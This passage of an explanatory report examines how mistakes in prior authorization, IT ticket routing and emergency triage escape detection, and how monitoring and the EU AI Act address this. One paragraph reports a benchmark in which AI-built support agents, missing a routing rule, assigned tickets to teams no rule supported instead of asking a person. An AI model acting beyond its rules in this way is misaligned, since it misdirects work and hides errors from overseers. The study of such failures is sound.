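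The effect on traditional Medicare patients may have been larger, because the counts also include people with other insurance. If traditional Medicare patients received half of the injections and nobody else's care changed, a 15% overall fall would mean a 30% fall in their injections.

Some of the missing procedures may also have been delayed rather than cancelled. If every patient waited an extra four weeks, four weeks' worth of procedures would move out of a 26-week study period, and the count would fall by 15% even if everyone eventually received treatment. The Washington hospitals' figures suggest an extra wait of at least two to six weeks. Monthly counts could help separate the two explanations, because a delay causes a temporary dip while cancelled care keeps the count low.

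Even a permanent fall would not show whether patients needed the care, and the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* states this limit. A count of injections does not show whether the patients who went without them met the coverage rules. The same 15% fall could result from preventing only unnecessary injections, only necessary ones, or a mixture.

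Part of the difficulty is that some doctors may stop asking. Take an invented group of 1,000 patients who would all have received an injection before the pilot:

| What happens under the pilot | Patients | Could CMS audit a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor approves the request, at once or after a resubmission | 850 | Yes |
| The contractor denies the request and the patient goes without | 50 | Yes |
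| The doctor never submits a request and the patient goes without | 100 | No |

The number of injections falls by 15%, but two thirds of the patients who go without one have no decision on file. Suppose a perfect audit found that 5 of the 50 denials were wrongful. Anywhere from 5 to 105 of the 150 patients could still have met the rules. Auditing more denials would not narrow that range, because auditors cannot select requests that nobody submitted.

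An evaluator could sample patients instead of requests. Reviewers could read randomly chosen medical records of people with the relevant back condition, in pilot states and elsewhere, and decide who met the rules for an injection without knowing who had received one. If a smaller share of eligible patients received injections in the pilot states, the program would probably be preventing or delaying covered care. The comparison would work only if the records contained enough detail and patients in the two groups of states were otherwise similar.

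CMS also planned to examine patients' later outcomes. In its 2025 call for applications from companies to join the pilot, it listed possible warning signs such as more surgery, new prescriptions for pain medication, emergency visits and deaths. These outcomes could reveal harm among people whose doctors never submitted a request. They would be less useful for identifying which denials were wrong, and statewide averages could hide serious harm to a small group of patients.

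### Congress and the pilot's future

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded in May that the notice creating the WISeR pilot was a rule, so the government should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO reasoned that the new reviews could change the outcome of claims and so substantially affected doctors' and patients' rights, even though the coverage rules stayed the same. GAO did not examine whether the contractors' denials were accurate.

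In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to end the pilot. The vote split along party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but that bill stalled. In early December 2026, the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11.

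CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031 and may add services. According to EFF, an internal plan from June 2025 mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Contractors now have three days to decide a routine request, which would be far too long for an air ambulance, and a successful appeal months later would not undo the harm.

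## Reassigned and reopened tickets as evidence of misrouting

A misrouted IT ticket often leaves evidence within hours, because the team that receives it can pass it on and the ticketing system logs every transfer. A wrongly denied insurance claim may leave no evidence unless somebody appeals. A help desk therefore gets much more feedback than an insurer gets from appeals, although much of it is misleading.

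When a ticket arrives, a dispatcher or a piece of software records its category, its priority and the team that should solve the problem. The category describes the problem, such as a failed login, and the priority determines how quickly somebody must respond. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a study of Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, describes a severity scale from 0 to 4. Incidents at levels 0 to 2 trigger a page to an on-call engineer, while those at level 4 can usually wait two or three days. The log then records each change of team, which *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) calls a transfer hop.

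### Turning the log into labels

An operator can extract at least four proxy labels from this log.

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final team | This team was responsible | The wrong team may have patched the problem or closed the ticket unsolved |
| Number of transfers | The first team was wrong | Teams also transfer tickets to share work or get information |
| Reopening | The first team did not solve the problem | The right team may have made a poor repair, and users who give up never reopen a ticket |
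| Time to resolution | Misrouting caused a delay | Hard problems take long anywhere, and a ticket closed unsolved looks fast |

At Microsoft, some teams fix incidents that belong to others, as internal policy allows. Pham and colleagues labeled each incident with the first team to mitigate it, so the label was sometimes wrong, and they added a separate field for the team responsible. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same weakness in software bug records, where the person listed on a report is often not the one who resolved it.

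Transfers are equally ambiguous evidence of misrouting. *Not My Bug!* (Guo and Zimmermann, 2011) identified five main reasons for reassigning Windows Vista bug reports: finding the root cause, working out who owned the faulty part, poor reports, disagreement about the right fix, and balancing workloads. In a follow-up survey with 118 responses, Microsoft employees judged on average only 17.6% of reassignments to be harmful.

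A report that went from one person to another and straight back was 16% more likely than average to be fixed, often because it returned with better information. When this happened at the end of the log, however, the report was slightly less likely to be fixed. Employees explained that these late transfers often reflected an argument about whether to fix the bug at all.

Reassignment rates also depend on whether a person or monitoring software reported the problem. In the study of generative AI services, 14.3% of incidents detected by people changed teams, while 9.3% of those detected by monitoring software did not reach the right team at the first attempt. The software usually puts the name of the affected service in the title. A help desk that starts receiving more reports from people may therefore see more transfers even if its routing has not worsened.

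### A log of five tickets

The following invented log comes from the company in the earlier example, which moved payroll logins to its finance systems team without updating its routing software.

| Ticket | First team | What happened | Final team | Right team | Reassigned | Misrouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payroll login fails | Service desk | The service desk passed it on | Finance systems | Finance systems | Yes | Yes |
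| 2. Payroll login fails | Service desk | The service desk reset the password, but the fault remains | Service desk | Finance systems | No | Yes |
| 3. Connection drops | Network team A | Team A was busy and gave it to team B | Network team B | Either network team | Yes | No |
| 4. Shared folder missing | Storage | The user stopped replying and the team closed it | Storage | Access management | No | Yes |
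| 5. Printer jammed | Service desk | The service desk fixed it | Service desk | Service desk | No | No |

The reassignment rate is 40% and the misrouting rate is 60%, but only ticket 1 counts towards both. The software routed only tickets 3 and 5 correctly, for an accuracy of 40%. If the company treats the final team as the right answer, it will instead count tickets 2, 4 and 5 as correct, for an accuracy of 60%.

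These labels do more damage when the company trains new software on them. Suppose 100 payroll tickets arrive in a month, all of which belong to finance systems under the new policy, and the service desk patches 70 and passes on 30. A model trained to predict the final team will send all such tickets to the service desk and score 70% against these labels, while a model that correctly sent them all to finance systems would score 30%. Each month of patched tickets adds more wrong labels, much as uncontested denials do when an insurer retrains on them.

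Language-model systems such as *TeleDoCTR* have the same weakness, and *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) describes future AI agents that would choose a developer partly by similarity to past assignments.

### Bug-tossing graphs

Software developers call the reassignment of a bug report "tossing". *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) analysed 445,000 reports from two open-source projects, the programming tool Eclipse and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Among verified bugs with an assigned developer, 44% in Eclipse and 37% in Mozilla had been reassigned at least once. A toss took 50 days on average.

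Their method predicts who will eventually fix a bug. Take three past routes, in which the last developer made the fix:

1. A → B → C → D
2. A → C → D → E
3. C → E → A → F → D

Developer C handled all three bugs. D fixed two of them and E fixed one, so the graph gives a 67% chance that a bug now with C belongs with D and a 33% chance that it belongs with E. D is therefore the first suggestion. The calculation is a Markov chain, so the result depends only on who has the bug now, not on who had it before.

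For Mozilla reports that had taken nine steps, the graph cut the route to an average of 2.5 steps. It helped little on short routes and sometimes lengthened them. In 30% to 40% of searches, the graph did not link the current developer to the one who fixed the bug.

The method treats the person who fixed the bug as the right destination and the earlier steps as waste. Guo and Zimmermann object that it may skip somebody whose work was essential. Oberhuber (2009), in *Bug Tossing Graphs*, a reply on the Eclipse developers' mailing list, pointed out that some developers on the charts had retired. Many of their "tosses" might have happened on a single day, when they gave up all their bugs. An operator can check for this by seeing whether one person transferred many tickets on the same date.

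### What misrouting cost Microsoft

In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) examined nine months of Azure incidents involving the team that runs its physical network. Misrouted incidents took on average ten times as long to resolve as those sent directly to the right team. Part of that gap may exist because difficult incidents are more likely to be misrouted. A more useful estimate compares each incident with its own best route. For 20% of the misrouted incidents that the network team resolved, sending them there directly would have more than halved the time. Gao and colleagues estimated that better routing across all teams could save 97.6 hours of investigation a day.

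Perfect routing would have reduced mitigation time by 47.4% for medium-severity incidents but by only 0.15% for the most severe ones, because every team joins those anyway. A transfer log is therefore least informative about the most severe incidents.

Gao and colleagues also read 200 rerouted incidents closely. In 122 of them, at least one team had investigated unnecessarily because its component was a reasonable suspect. In 28, the cause was the customer's configuration or an excessive workload, so no team at Microsoft was at fault.

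The researchers proposed giving each team its own classifier, called a Scout, which predicts whether that team is responsible for an incident. The network team's Scout identifies the machines named in an incident, collects data such as their reboots and lost network traffic, and compares the pattern with past incidents. When it attributed an incident to the network team, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the existing process. It found 97.7% of the team's incidents, up from 91.9%.

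These figures use the team that owned the incident at closure as ground truth. In production, that label was sometimes wrong because engineers had solved an incident without formally transferring it. Retraining gave extra weight to incidents where the Scout had disagreed with the label, so when the Scout was right and the label was wrong, the next version was trained more heavily on the error. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the incident's text, which often reveals the right team. Despite frequent retraining, the Scout's accuracy fell as low as 50% during a few weeks in a two-year period, which they attribute to concept drift.

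### Language models that route incidents

Microsoft has since built Triangle, a system in which several AI agents each represent a team and vote on who should take an incident. In *Triangle*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared the system's first choice with the team that finally resolved the incident, and the two matched in 64% to 97% of cases across six services. In a separate test on three months of resolved incidents, the first choice was right 54.7% of the time, and the system reached the right team within five attempts in 91.7% of cases.

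The live accuracy figures may be too high because once Triangle assigns a ticket to a team that patches it, that team becomes the final team and the choice counts as correct. The time until the right team became involved fell by 18% to 91% after the launch, but there was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes agents that each accept or reject incidents for a single team, with 90% accuracy. An engineer reviews the incidents an agent accepts, but the agent can send rejected ones elsewhere without review. If it wrongly rejects an incident and another team patches it, the log will not show the mistake. An auditor should therefore sample rejections separately.

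In *Intelligent Triage*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a later system at Azure that breaks old routing decisions into reasoning steps and reuses them. They report a 10-percentage-point increase in accuracy. The system can also reuse steps that depend on an outdated division of work.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes software that routes mobile app crashes by looking up which team owns the code that failed. If it finds no match, a person chooses the team. About 85% of cases go to the correct team. A record of code ownership can also serve as a label that does not depend on who closed past tickets, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

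### Wrong priorities and dismissed alerts

A ticket can reach the right team with the wrong priority. That team has no reason to transfer it, so the log shows no sign of the error while an urgent problem waits. Guo and Zimmermann found that many low-severity bugs sat in somebody's queue.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulates a support desk where a language model assigns each ticket one of five priorities with about 85% accuracy, and only tickets it rates critical go to a human specialist. Overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model rates urgent tickets. A model with 85% accuracy makes 150 errors in 1,000 tickets, so if 20 of those tickets were critical, it could underrate all 20.

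A later increase in priority is a better proxy for an error in the first rating than a transfer is, although the problem may have got worse since then. Windows Vista bugs whose severity was upgraded had about 3.7 times the odds of being reassigned more than five times, after adjusting for other recorded factors. The upgrade usually prompted people to look harder for the cause. More transfers can therefore mean that staff have noticed an error in priority and are correcting it.

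Misrouting is even harder to detect in security alerts. If software dismisses a real intrusion as harmless, no team receives the alert, and no user complains because the attacker has good reason to avoid notice. The alert closes within seconds and is never transferred or reopened, so it counts as a success by every measure in the log.

ByteDance's system for escalating cloud support tickets has a similar blind spot. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system processed 20,066 tickets in five months and escalated 2,012. Staff voted on 472 of the escalated tickets, and about 81% of the votes were favourable. Nobody voted on the 18,054 tickets that the system did not escalate.

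The best version had a recall of 91.2% on 160 tickets with votes. But two versions were running at the time, and the test included only tickets that at least one of them had escalated, so tickets that both missed did not lower either version's recall. If the votes are representative, about 1,630 escalations were right. True recall for the whole period would then be 90% if 1% of the other tickets also needed escalation, and 64% if 5% did.

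Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts helps, but real intrusions may be too rare for it to find. If one dismissed alert in 5,000 is real, a sample of 500 has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Test tickets, second routing and later outages

An operator can submit test tickets whose correct answer it already knows. On the day the company reassigns payroll logins, the operator could submit ten realistic payroll tickets and see, without waiting for labels, that all ten go to the service desk. A security team can also stage harmless attacks and count how many alerts the software dismisses. Staff should be able to remove these cases from the training data. The results cover only the kinds of case somebody thought to test, so they do not estimate the overall error rate.

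In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), seven language models each built a support agent, and the researchers deleted the rule assigning one type of request to a team. For those requests, the agent should have left the team unchanged or asked a person. In 57 of 70 attempts, the ticket ended up with a plausible engineering team that no rule supported, and 8 attempts passed. The agents built by five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, failed on all ten tickets. In a live system, that engineering team might have solved the problem, and the log would then have shown the guess as correct.

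Sending some tickets to a second team at random tests whether that team would do better. The company could send a random half of 200 payroll tickets to the service desk and the rest to finance systems, then count how many users report the same fault again within a month. If 40 of the service desk's users do and 10 of finance systems' users do, finance systems is solving problems that the service desk fixes only temporarily. For most kinds of ticket, it takes less work to draw a small random sample, using the sample sizes and weights described earlier, and have a second dispatcher choose a team for each ticket without seeing the first choice.

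An operator can find priority errors by searching the low-priority tickets from the month before each major outage for the same fault. TickIt links similar tickets by summarising each problem and comparing the summaries numerically. At its best setting, it had 93% precision and 85% recall. It compares new tickets only with open ones, so the operator would have to include closed tickets. Security staff can search dismissed alerts in the same way after discovering a breach.

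This search needs a comparison with periods that had no outage, because almost any outage looks predictable afterwards. Suppose 6 of 10 outages followed a low-priority ticket about the same component, but 5 of 10 randomly chosen months without an outage also followed such a ticket. Then the tickets were weak predictors of an outage, and their low priority may have been reasonable.

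## Emergency intake: finding urgent patients who were sent to wait

An emergency department that wrongly tells a patient to wait may not learn of the mistake until the patient collapses. If the patient goes home and becomes seriously ill there, the department may never find out. Hospitals usually judge triage by what happened to patients afterwards, but treatment changes those outcomes, and some occur outside the hospital.

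### The Emergency Severity Index

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 70% of US emergency departments use this five-level scale to sort patients. A nurse assigns each patient a level on arrival, using judgement and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

| Level | Typical patient | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
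| 1 | Needs lifesaving treatment at once | Care within minutes |
| 2 | At high risk | Care within minutes |
| 3 | Will probably need two or more types of resource | Often a long wait |
| 4 | Will probably need one | Often a separate area for quick treatment |
| 5 | Will probably need none | Often a separate area for quick treatment |

Laboratory tests, X-rays and intravenous fluids count as resources, but tablets and splints do not. Five blood tests count as one resource. Levels 3 to 5 therefore depend more on expected workload than on danger. According to *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage*, an article in the emergency physicians' magazine ACEP Now, 50% to 70% of patients are in level 3. An urgent patient placed there by mistake joins the largest group of people waiting.

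### Where AI enters

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe software that checks emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency, and software that shows staff which waiting call to answer first. Software at a hospital's front desk can suggest a triage level or set the order of the queue. Online symptom checkers and general chatbots offer advice to people who have not yet contacted a hospital.

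Errors are easiest to trace at the front desk, because a clinician eventually examines everyone who stays, and hardest to trace with a chatbot. If a chatbot tells someone with a dangerous infection to see a doctor in two days, the company has a record of the conversation but doesn't learn the outcome. The hospital that later treats the person knows the outcome but can't connect it to the chatbot's advice, because it doesn't have the conversation.

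### What happened to the patient afterwards

Hospitals use several later events as proxy labels for undertriage.

| Event after a low rating | How it can wrongly suggest undertriage | How it can miss undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Critical intervention, such as a breathing tube | The patient got worse in a way nobody could have predicted | The patient left before anyone recognised the illness |
| Intensive care | The hospital admits mild cases when it has free beds | The unit was full, or early treatment worked |
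| Return visit | The patient had a new problem or a planned check | The patient went to another hospital |
| Death | The patient was dying of an illness that faster care could not have changed | The patient died elsewhere and nobody linked the records |

Prompt treatment can make a correct rating look like a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients arrive with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and all of them need antibiotics at once. If the department treats them immediately, 10 end up in intensive care, compared with 30 if it makes them wait. A hospital that used intensive care admission as its label for urgency would count 90 of the promptly treated patients as overtriaged and 70 of those who waited as correctly triaged, although all 100 were urgent. Software trained on either set of labels would learn that most patients with early sepsis can wait. Schubert and colleagues'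 heart-attack models, described earlier, went wrong for a related reason.

A low rating can also appear correct because of the care it leads to. A clinician in the quick-treatment area may order fewer tests for a patient than a colleague in the main department would. The patient then seems to have needed few resources, which matches the original rating.

Admission habits also affect measured undertriage. Sax and colleagues note that emergency physicians can differ twofold in how often they admit patients. If a hospital opens more intensive care beds and fills them with milder cases, measured undertriage will rise even if triage has not changed.

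Death is the least ambiguous event, but its connection with triage may be unclear. *Comment on van Wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) cites a comparison of three triage scales in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 0.8% under the Emergency Severity Index, and 6.3% and 12.4% under the other two. Undertriage could explain part of the difference, but so could giving low priority to dying patients who came for comfort care rather than life-saving treatment.

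### How often nurses get it wrong

An AI system's error rate is hard to judge without a human error rate for comparison. Sax and colleagues calculated a human rate from 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five physicians and three nurses first agreed on which treatments and events indicate critical illness. A "first-hour critical event" here means one that occurs within an hour of arrival, such as mechanical ventilation, a transfusion, admission to intensive care, or death. "Other critical events" include the same events later in the visit and treatment with certain drugs.

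| Level the nurse assigned | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two resources and no critical event |
| 2 | A first-hour critical event | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Any critical event | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Any critical or lesser listed intervention, more than one resource, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any critical or lesser listed intervention, any resource, or admission | Not possible |

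By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. They gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who had a critical event. Sax and colleagues classed 57,794 cases as meaningful undertriage, or about one in 75 of all patients in levels 3 to 5. Most of these were patients in levels 3 and 4 who had a critical event.

Nurses also gave too low a level to 60.9% of patients with a first-hour critical event. Most of these patients were in level 2, but 14.1% were in level 3 or below. Of the two language models described earlier from *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, one undertriaged only slightly more of the most urgent cases than the nurses did, and the other placed patients at least two levels too low about three times as often as the nurses. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases and standards.

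The nurses' figures have limits of their own:

- The definitions use everything that happened during the visit, which no nurse could know on arrival. Even perfect judgement would produce some "errors".
- Reviewers agreed with the algorithm on 96% of 200 randomly chosen records. At a rate of 3.3%, only about seven of those records would involve undertriage, so the check mainly confirms the other categories.
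- The study left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them. Some may have been urgent patients who gave up waiting.
- The hospitals used version 4 of the scale. Version 5 came out in 2023 with clearer instructions and new material on bias.

The data also contain a clear case of systematic misclassification. In 11,984 visits, nurses chose level 3 for a patient who later received concentrated dextrose, a sugar solution used to treat dangerously low blood sugar. These visits make up about a fifth of all meaningful undertriage. More than half of the patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest that a more urgent level might have led to earlier meals, glucose checks or medication, so some patients may have become ill while they waited.

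After adjustment for other recorded factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. The risk was 30% higher for patients taking insulin or a similar drug. Undertriage rates differed threefold between hospitals.

Patients whose main language was not English had a 5% lower measured risk, perhaps because they received more careful triage. But the measure depends on treatment, so the risk would also appear lower if doctors recognised fewer critical illnesses in these patients and therefore gave fewer critical treatments. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI* describes a 2026 study of children's behavioural health visits that found the opposite pattern, with 31% higher odds of undertriage for Spanish-speaking families. A hospital therefore can't assume that an adult result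 applies to children. The medical news site MDedge reports that nurses at the same Kaiser hospitals undertriaged 7.4% of children, more than twice the adult rate.

### Chatbots tested on written emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers health guidance. A month later, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced the first independent safety evaluation of the product. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, which gave 960 answers. Three physicians independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

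*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot undertriaged 52% of emergencies and overtriaged 65% of non-urgent cases, but did well on the two middle levels of urgency. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised familiar emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but underrated the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and early respiratory failure.

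The chatbot was also much more likely to give less urgent advice when a case included wording that played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). If 10% of answers were not urgent enough without such wording, about 57% would be with it. People who write to a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance may well play down their symptoms. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender.

The 960 answers cover only 60 medical situations, so they provide less evidence than 960 independent answers would. If 15 of those situations were emergencies, and the chatbot tended to give the same advice in every version of a situation, the true rate could be about 25 percentage points above or below 52%. The result may also not apply to other kinds of emergency, since the psychiatric test described earlier found almost the opposite pattern.

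Written cases come with an agreed answer, so a company can rerun them whenever it changes its model, without waiting to learn what the correct answer was. But they usually state the relevant facts clearly, and nobody has to decide whether to follow the advice, so they do not measure how many people come to harm.

Studies of real patients include those behaviours, but their labels are less reliable. Sax and colleagues cite an electronic triage system that identified more of the patients who needed admission than the Emergency Severity Index did. They also cite models that accurately predicted hospital or intensive care admission for new patients, though hospitals had not yet used these models in real time. Both results depend on doctors' admission decisions. For a tool that advises people at home, even a missing emergency visit is ambiguous, as noted earlier.

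### A monitor for low-priority patients

A hospital could combine linked records with random reviews as follows:

1. At intake, save the software's level, the nurse's final level, the software version, and the patient's age, language and main complaint. If a nurse corrects the software, the final level alone would hide the software's mistake.
2. Link every visit to later treatment, visits to other hospitals and the death register. Include patients who left without seeing a clinician.
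3. Within days, send reviewers every low-priority patient with a warning event, such as intensive care or a return visit that led to admission, along with a random share of the others. Add deaths and visits elsewhere as those records arrive.
4. Show reviewers only what staff knew on arrival, and have them choose a level before they see the software's choice or the outcome.
5. Then reveal the outcome and have them record whether the patient needed faster care.

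The last two steps distinguish between different faults. If reviewers also choose a low level but the patient was critically ill, the intake questions may have missed something, or the illness may have been undetectable. If reviewers choose a high level and the patient recovered without help, the AI's low rating was still unsafe, but a search for bad outcomes would not find the case.

Linking records can itself introduce bias. Suppose 2% of patients in each of two language groups have a warning event elsewhere. If the hospital matches 95% of records in one group but only 75% in the other, perhaps because staff spell unfamiliar names inconsistently, it will measure rates of 1.9% and 1.5%, and the group with the lower match rate will seem safer. The hospital should therefore report the share of patients it matched in each group.

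### How many reviews it takes

Missed emergencies are rare among low-priority patients, and the number of reviews depends heavily on the definition.

| Missed emergency | Share of patients in levels 3 to 5 (Sax and colleagues) | Random reviews needed to find one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful undertriage | 1.3% | 75 |
| First-hour critical event | 0.09% | About 1,100 |

To estimate a rate of 1.3% to within half a percentage point, a hospital would need about 2,000 random reviews, or 40 weeks at 50 a week. Linked records reduce the work. Take an invented department with 1,000 low-priority patients a week:

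| One year | Low-priority patients | Missed emergencies | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning event in the records | 2,080 | 520 | 2,080 |
| No warning event | 49,920 | 156 | 2,600 |
| Total | 52,000 | 676 | 4,680 |

If the department reviewed only patients with a warning event, it would miss 156 of the 676 cases. The random reviews should find about eight of those 156, each representing about 19 patients. The standard error of the yearly total is about 53 cases, compared with 82 if the department had chosen all 4,680 reviews at random. But the random reviews find only about one missed emergency every six weeks, so an alarm chart based on them alone would be slow. The department therefore also needs a chart of warning events.

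Comparisons between groups require even more reviews. The department would need about 1,700 reviews from each of two language groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's undertriage rate is twice the other's (2.7% compared with 1.3%). About 8% of the Kaiser visits were by patients whose main language was not English. With 50 plain random reviews a week, only four would come from this group, and the comparison would take eight years. If half of the reviews came from each group, it would take about 16 months.

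For some complaints, searching the records works much better than random review. An average Kaiser hospital sees about two of the dextrose cases a week. A weekly list of low-priority patients who received dextrose would include all of them, while 50 random reviews a week would find one about every seven weeks. But someone has to think of making that list, and the random reviews can suggest which complaints to search for next.

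### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and emergency triage software can qualify in two ways. Software that counts as a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Other emergency triage software falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines say this point covers software that orders an emergency department's queue without making a clinical assessment, chatbots that triage mental health crises, and tools that only advise a call-taker, so the duties apply even when a human makes the final decision. Software that only transcribes calls is not covered.

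Classification depends on what the provider, usually the developer, intends the system to do. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain may therefore fall outside point 5(d). The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, also excludes systems that check health insurance claims, at least under the point on insurance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties, which had been due to start in August 2026.

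| | Triage software under Annex III | Triage software that is a high-risk medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Main high-risk rules apply from | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Harm to a patient's health | Report under the AI Act, unless another EU law already requires an equivalent report | Report under medical device law |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law, such as discrimination | Report under the AI Act | Report under the AI Act |

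Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The rules for devices may change again because, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission has separately proposed that most high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly.

Article 72, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Post-market monitoring by providers*, also requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance after sale and throughout its lifetime. The data may come from hospitals or other sources, but a provider that only waited for complaints would not meet this standard. The 2026 regulation dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by September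 2, 2027.

### When a late discovery starts the clock

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the hospital using the system becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. Providers of triage software therefore appear to have no duty to report under it before the dates in the table.

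Take an invented case from 2028, involving software under Annex III:

- March 1: the software gives a patient low priority, and the patient goes home.
- March 4: the patient dies.
- April 20: the hospital links the death record to the visit and suspects the rating.
- April 24: a reviewer concludes that the rating probably contributed.

Article 73 does not specify how much evidence amounts to awareness, so a cautious provider would count the reporting period from April 20 and report by April 30. It may submit an incomplete report first and add the reviewer's findings later. The hospital's awareness may count, so the hospital should tell the provider the same day. The period does not start on March 1, when the error occurred. It probably does not start on March 4, even if the hospital hears of the death that day, because the Act defines a serious incident as one in which the AI system led to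 the harm.

The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. If it wants to retrain the software at once, it should notify them first and keep a copy of the old version.

A statistical finding fits these rules less easily. Suppose random reviews show that the software undertriages 3% of patients with one complaint, but reviewers cannot connect any particular injury to the error. The provider's monitoring duties would require it to correct the fault, but it might have no incident to report. Article 73 also sets no deadline for discovering an incident. If a hospital never links its death records, the reporting period may never begin, so the monitoring plan has to specify which records to link and how often.
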